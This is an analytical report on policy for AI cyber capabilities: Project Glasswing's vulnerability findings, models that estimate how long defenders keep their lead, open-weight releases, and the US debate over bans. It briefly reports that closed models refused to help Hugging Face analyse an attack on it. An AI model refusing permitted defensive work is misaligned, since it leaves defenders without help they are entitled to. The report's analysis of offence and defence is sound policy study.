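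Too few people were available to check and repair flaws. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By contrast, companies using Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. They were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer.

Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them. It has since published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check the details against it once Anthropic releases them. Until then, they can't judge how much danger the programme removed.

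### The defenders without access

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so partners were at most 0.2% of those likely to need access.

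Many of the others benefited indirectly. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But Mozilla can't fix a small company's own website or a hospital's badly configured server, and attackers in 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses of that kind.

On 12 June the US government narrowed access further by barring foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026). Such an order affects foreign defenders as well as attackers, and this one came ten days after Anthropic extended the programme abroad. eWeek reported that officials later allowed a limited return of the Mythos models.

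Wider access came only on 21 August, when Anthropic offered business customers scans by Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The business customers had a head start of about a week over people who downloaded GLM-5.3, compared with about 20 weeks for the original partners.

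Anthropic had expected more time. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5 had already come close by then, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months later. These are only two developers, but a single open release is enough to end the window. Glasswing did give trusted defenders a head start, as Fasano and colleagues maintain, but it was long only for a few hundred organisations, and repairs to open-source software fell far behind the discovery of flaws.

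### Whom withholding delays

Commey uses the same constant yearly rates to compare how long different people wait when a developer withholds a model. An actor who finds substitutes at a rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of still lacking one after t years. Publishing the weights adds something only for those who still lack a substitute. The average capability that release adds is therefore

q × e^(−λt),

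where q is how useful the model is to that actor. The table sets q to 1 for everyone and t to one year.

| Actor | Yearly rate | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

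At these rates, withholding a model hurts ordinary defenders more than it hurts the most capable attackers, which is an argument for publishing it. But withholding it delays opportunists more than either group.

Small unaffiliated groups are mostly opportunists, because they can seldom realistically train, steal or distill a model. The main exception is resold access. A group that can find a reseller in a month or so would gain almost nothing from publication after a year, though resold access has been much more limited for restricted models such as Mythos.

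One company's decision to withhold a model delays small groups only until any other developer openly releases a comparable one. Commey includes such releases in the rates but treats each actor's wait as independent, whereas GLM-5.3 became available to everyone on the same day.

Whether release does more good than harm depends on what each actor does with the model. Release adds 0.39 units of capability for adversaries and 1 for opportunists, or 1.39 in total, compared with 0.50 for defenders. If a unit does equal harm when used by either adversaries or opportunists, release breaks even only if a unit used by defenders prevents about 2.8 times as much harm as a unit used by attackers causes. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm per unit, because most lack skill, the harmful total falls to 0.49 and the two sides are almost equal. The result therefore depends heavily on how much damage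 unskilled attackers can do, which nobody has measured well.

### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey also calculates the chance that a defender deploys protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate m, adversaries find substitutes at a rate s, and the window lasts T years, the chance is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

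| Case | m | s | T | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year window | 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Window twice as long | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 64% |
| Deployment twice as fast | 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 74% |
| Open-source repairs during Glasswing, rough estimate | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 29% |

Faster repairs help more than extra time here. At m = 2, even an endless window would be enough only 68% of the time, because some adversaries would find a substitute before the repairs were finished.

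The Glasswing estimate assumes that all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May. Maintainers would then have patched 39% of those flaws in about 164 days, a rate of about 1.1 per year. The 0.38-year window is the 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Many reports arrived partway through that period, so their maintainers had less time than the calculation allows. Partners repairing their own software probably patched flaws much faster.

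Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument, not from data. The model treats access as all or nothing, keeps each rate constant, and ignores repairs that fail and leaks from the selected defenders. Its policy rankings are equally tentative. With the standard values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than publishing a model with removable safeguards. But Commey searched only windows of up to two years and warns against treating 1.72 as a recommendation.

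Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the assumed ranges. Permanent control came out best in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most. This again makes harm by small, unskilled attackers one of the most important things to measure.

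### When better defence can make up for wider access

Defenders with closed models can stay ahead of attackers with open ones for as long as the lag lasts. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders also far outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Saxe adds that for several years attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people, but these have not transformed their operations.

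The difficulty is that an attacker needs one open weakness, while a defender has to close nearly all of them. Suppose a system has k flaws, defenders repair a share f, and an attacker has a chance g of finding each flaw that remains. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − g(1 − f))^k.

With 100 flaws and g = 10%, the attacker almost always succeeds if defenders repair 39% of them, succeeds 63% of the time if they repair 90%, and 9.5% of the time if they repair 99%. A stronger model that finds every flaw therefore helps defenders little if they don't repair what it finds.

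In this formula, a weaker attacker has the same effect as better repairs. If g falls from 10% to 1%, a defender who has repaired 90% of the flaws is as safe as one who had repaired 99% was before. But unlike repairs, that protection lasts only until attackers get a better model.

Giving defenders access to a model first works well when one organisation controls the software and can update every copy quickly. Browsers come close, although GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions released after Glasswing began. A hospital scanner that no longer receives updates is much harder to protect. Defenders can use a better model to find its flaws but cannot make the manufacturer repair them, so the hospital would have to disconnect or replace the scanner.

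Pathogens are even harder to defend against. A stronger model might help scientists design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to each person separately. If design took one month and everything else took 11, a model that designed the vaccine instantly would save only one month of the 12. An attacker could use a weaker model, as long as it was good enough to help with a single workable pathogen.

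A five-month delay is enough for about 20 weekly browser updates, but not for a country to build vaccine factories. Short delays are therefore less useful in biology than in software, and long restrictions are more useful. Restrictions may also burden defenders less in biology, because repairing software takes much the same skill as attacking it, while a hospital preparing for an outbreak does not need instructions for making the virus. Some scientists do need detailed knowledge of virology, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that filters on the subject could hinder students and research against disease.

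Other biological defences do not depend on who has the better model. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence whatever model the customer used.

### Which routes the policies close

Policies can delay the spread of a capability or reduce the harm that follows. The table lists what each main policy can and cannot prevent.

| Policy | What it closes or slows | What remains open to a small group |
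|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to closed models | Resale and large-scale distillation | Any comparable open-weight model |
| Chip controls | Training by rival developers | Weights already trained, and rented chips |
| Rules for publishing weights | Publication in countries with the rules | Publication elsewhere |
| Staged release | Publication, for a limited time | Another developer's release |
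| Societal adaptation | None | Every route, but attacks succeed less often or do less damage |

Limits on access matter most to small groups when no comparable open model exists, because buying resold access is then their quickest route to the capability. These limits can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to analyse the attack on it. Commey suggests that hospitals, utilities and other critical services arrange a fallback in advance. They could keep an approved model on their own machines, or ask a developer for an emergency mode that identified responders can use.

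Chip controls could delay the next GLM or Kimi by limiting the computing power of Chinese developers, but Commey points out that they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. But in May it confirmed that companies with headquarters in China still need a licence for covered chips wherever they operate. Neither rule would do much to stop a small group from renting eight GPUs for a week.

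Publication rules face the problem that the earliest release sets the date for everyone. If developers would publish comparable models at times T₁, T₂ and so on, small groups gain access at

min(T₁, T₂, …).

Suppose an American developer would publish after six months and a Chinese developer after five. An American ban would then not delay small groups at all. If the American developer would have published after two months, the same ban would delay small groups by three months.

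China's rules impose security assessments and other duties on AI services offered to the public in China, but they give the government no way to recall weights that people abroad have downloaded. China also promotes open-source AI internationally.

Staged release has the same weakness. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. A longer delay helps only if no one else publishes first and defenders use the time. Commey therefore recommends ending the delay when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date.

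Adaptation assumes that the capability will spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or less attractive; defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. For attacks on a hospital, these could be agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better intrusion detection, and spare systems that keep the wards running. If such measures halved the number of attempts, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success, expected harm would fall to an eighth of its previous level.

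Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a supplement to controls, which become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They call a society's capacity to adapt its "resilience". Adaptation is weakest against irreversible damage, such as a pandemic, which no compensation scheme can undo.

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house aimed at the repair bottleneck. It collects AI-assisted reports of flaws, checks and ranks them, and sends them to government and critical infrastructure defenders. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs follow. If Gold Eagle mainly passes on more reports, it could lengthen the repair queue that Glasswing exposed.

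### The American debate over open weights

The June order against Anthropic made supporters of open models fear that they would be next. Lambert and Xu called a ban "a grave mistake" and argued that open-source technology is secure and supports economic growth. Most of the largest technology companies then backed an open letter against a ban, according to *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026).

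Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. It wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and stronger action against chip smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. Iaso considers this effectively a ban. Whether it is depends on the criteria for passing. If testers first removed a model's refusals and then failed any model with strong hacking skills, less capable models could still pass, but the most capable open-weight models would fail, because no developer has safeguards that reliably survive publication.

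The best argument against restriction is that open models already exist. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, have both argued that restricting American models alone does not slow the spread. In their view, it leaves open-source distribution to China and handicaps American defenders. Baptista and Chen report a related argument from Z.ai, that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Glasswing reached these defenders last, which supports Z.ai's complaint.

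The first open release at each capability level still matters. Had Anthropic published Mythos Preview's weights in April, small groups would have had its exploit-building skills about 20 weeks earlier, and no later decision could have undone the release. But this justifies controls only on a model that is ahead of everything people can already download, not on one that merely matches GLM-5.3. Because Chinese developers were publishing the strongest open weights in late 2026, a rule that bound only American open-weight developers would barely delay small groups, and it could hurt defenders who avoid Chinese software.

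In early October, Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, thought the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 weakened the case for a ban, according to *GLM-5.3*. He was unsettled later that month by a wave of critical flaws, including one in GitLab, a service for storing and building software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like "the system working", with more people now trying to repair the internet's software. A count of disclosed flaws cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a flaw may be disclosed after a defender finds it or after an attacker uses it.
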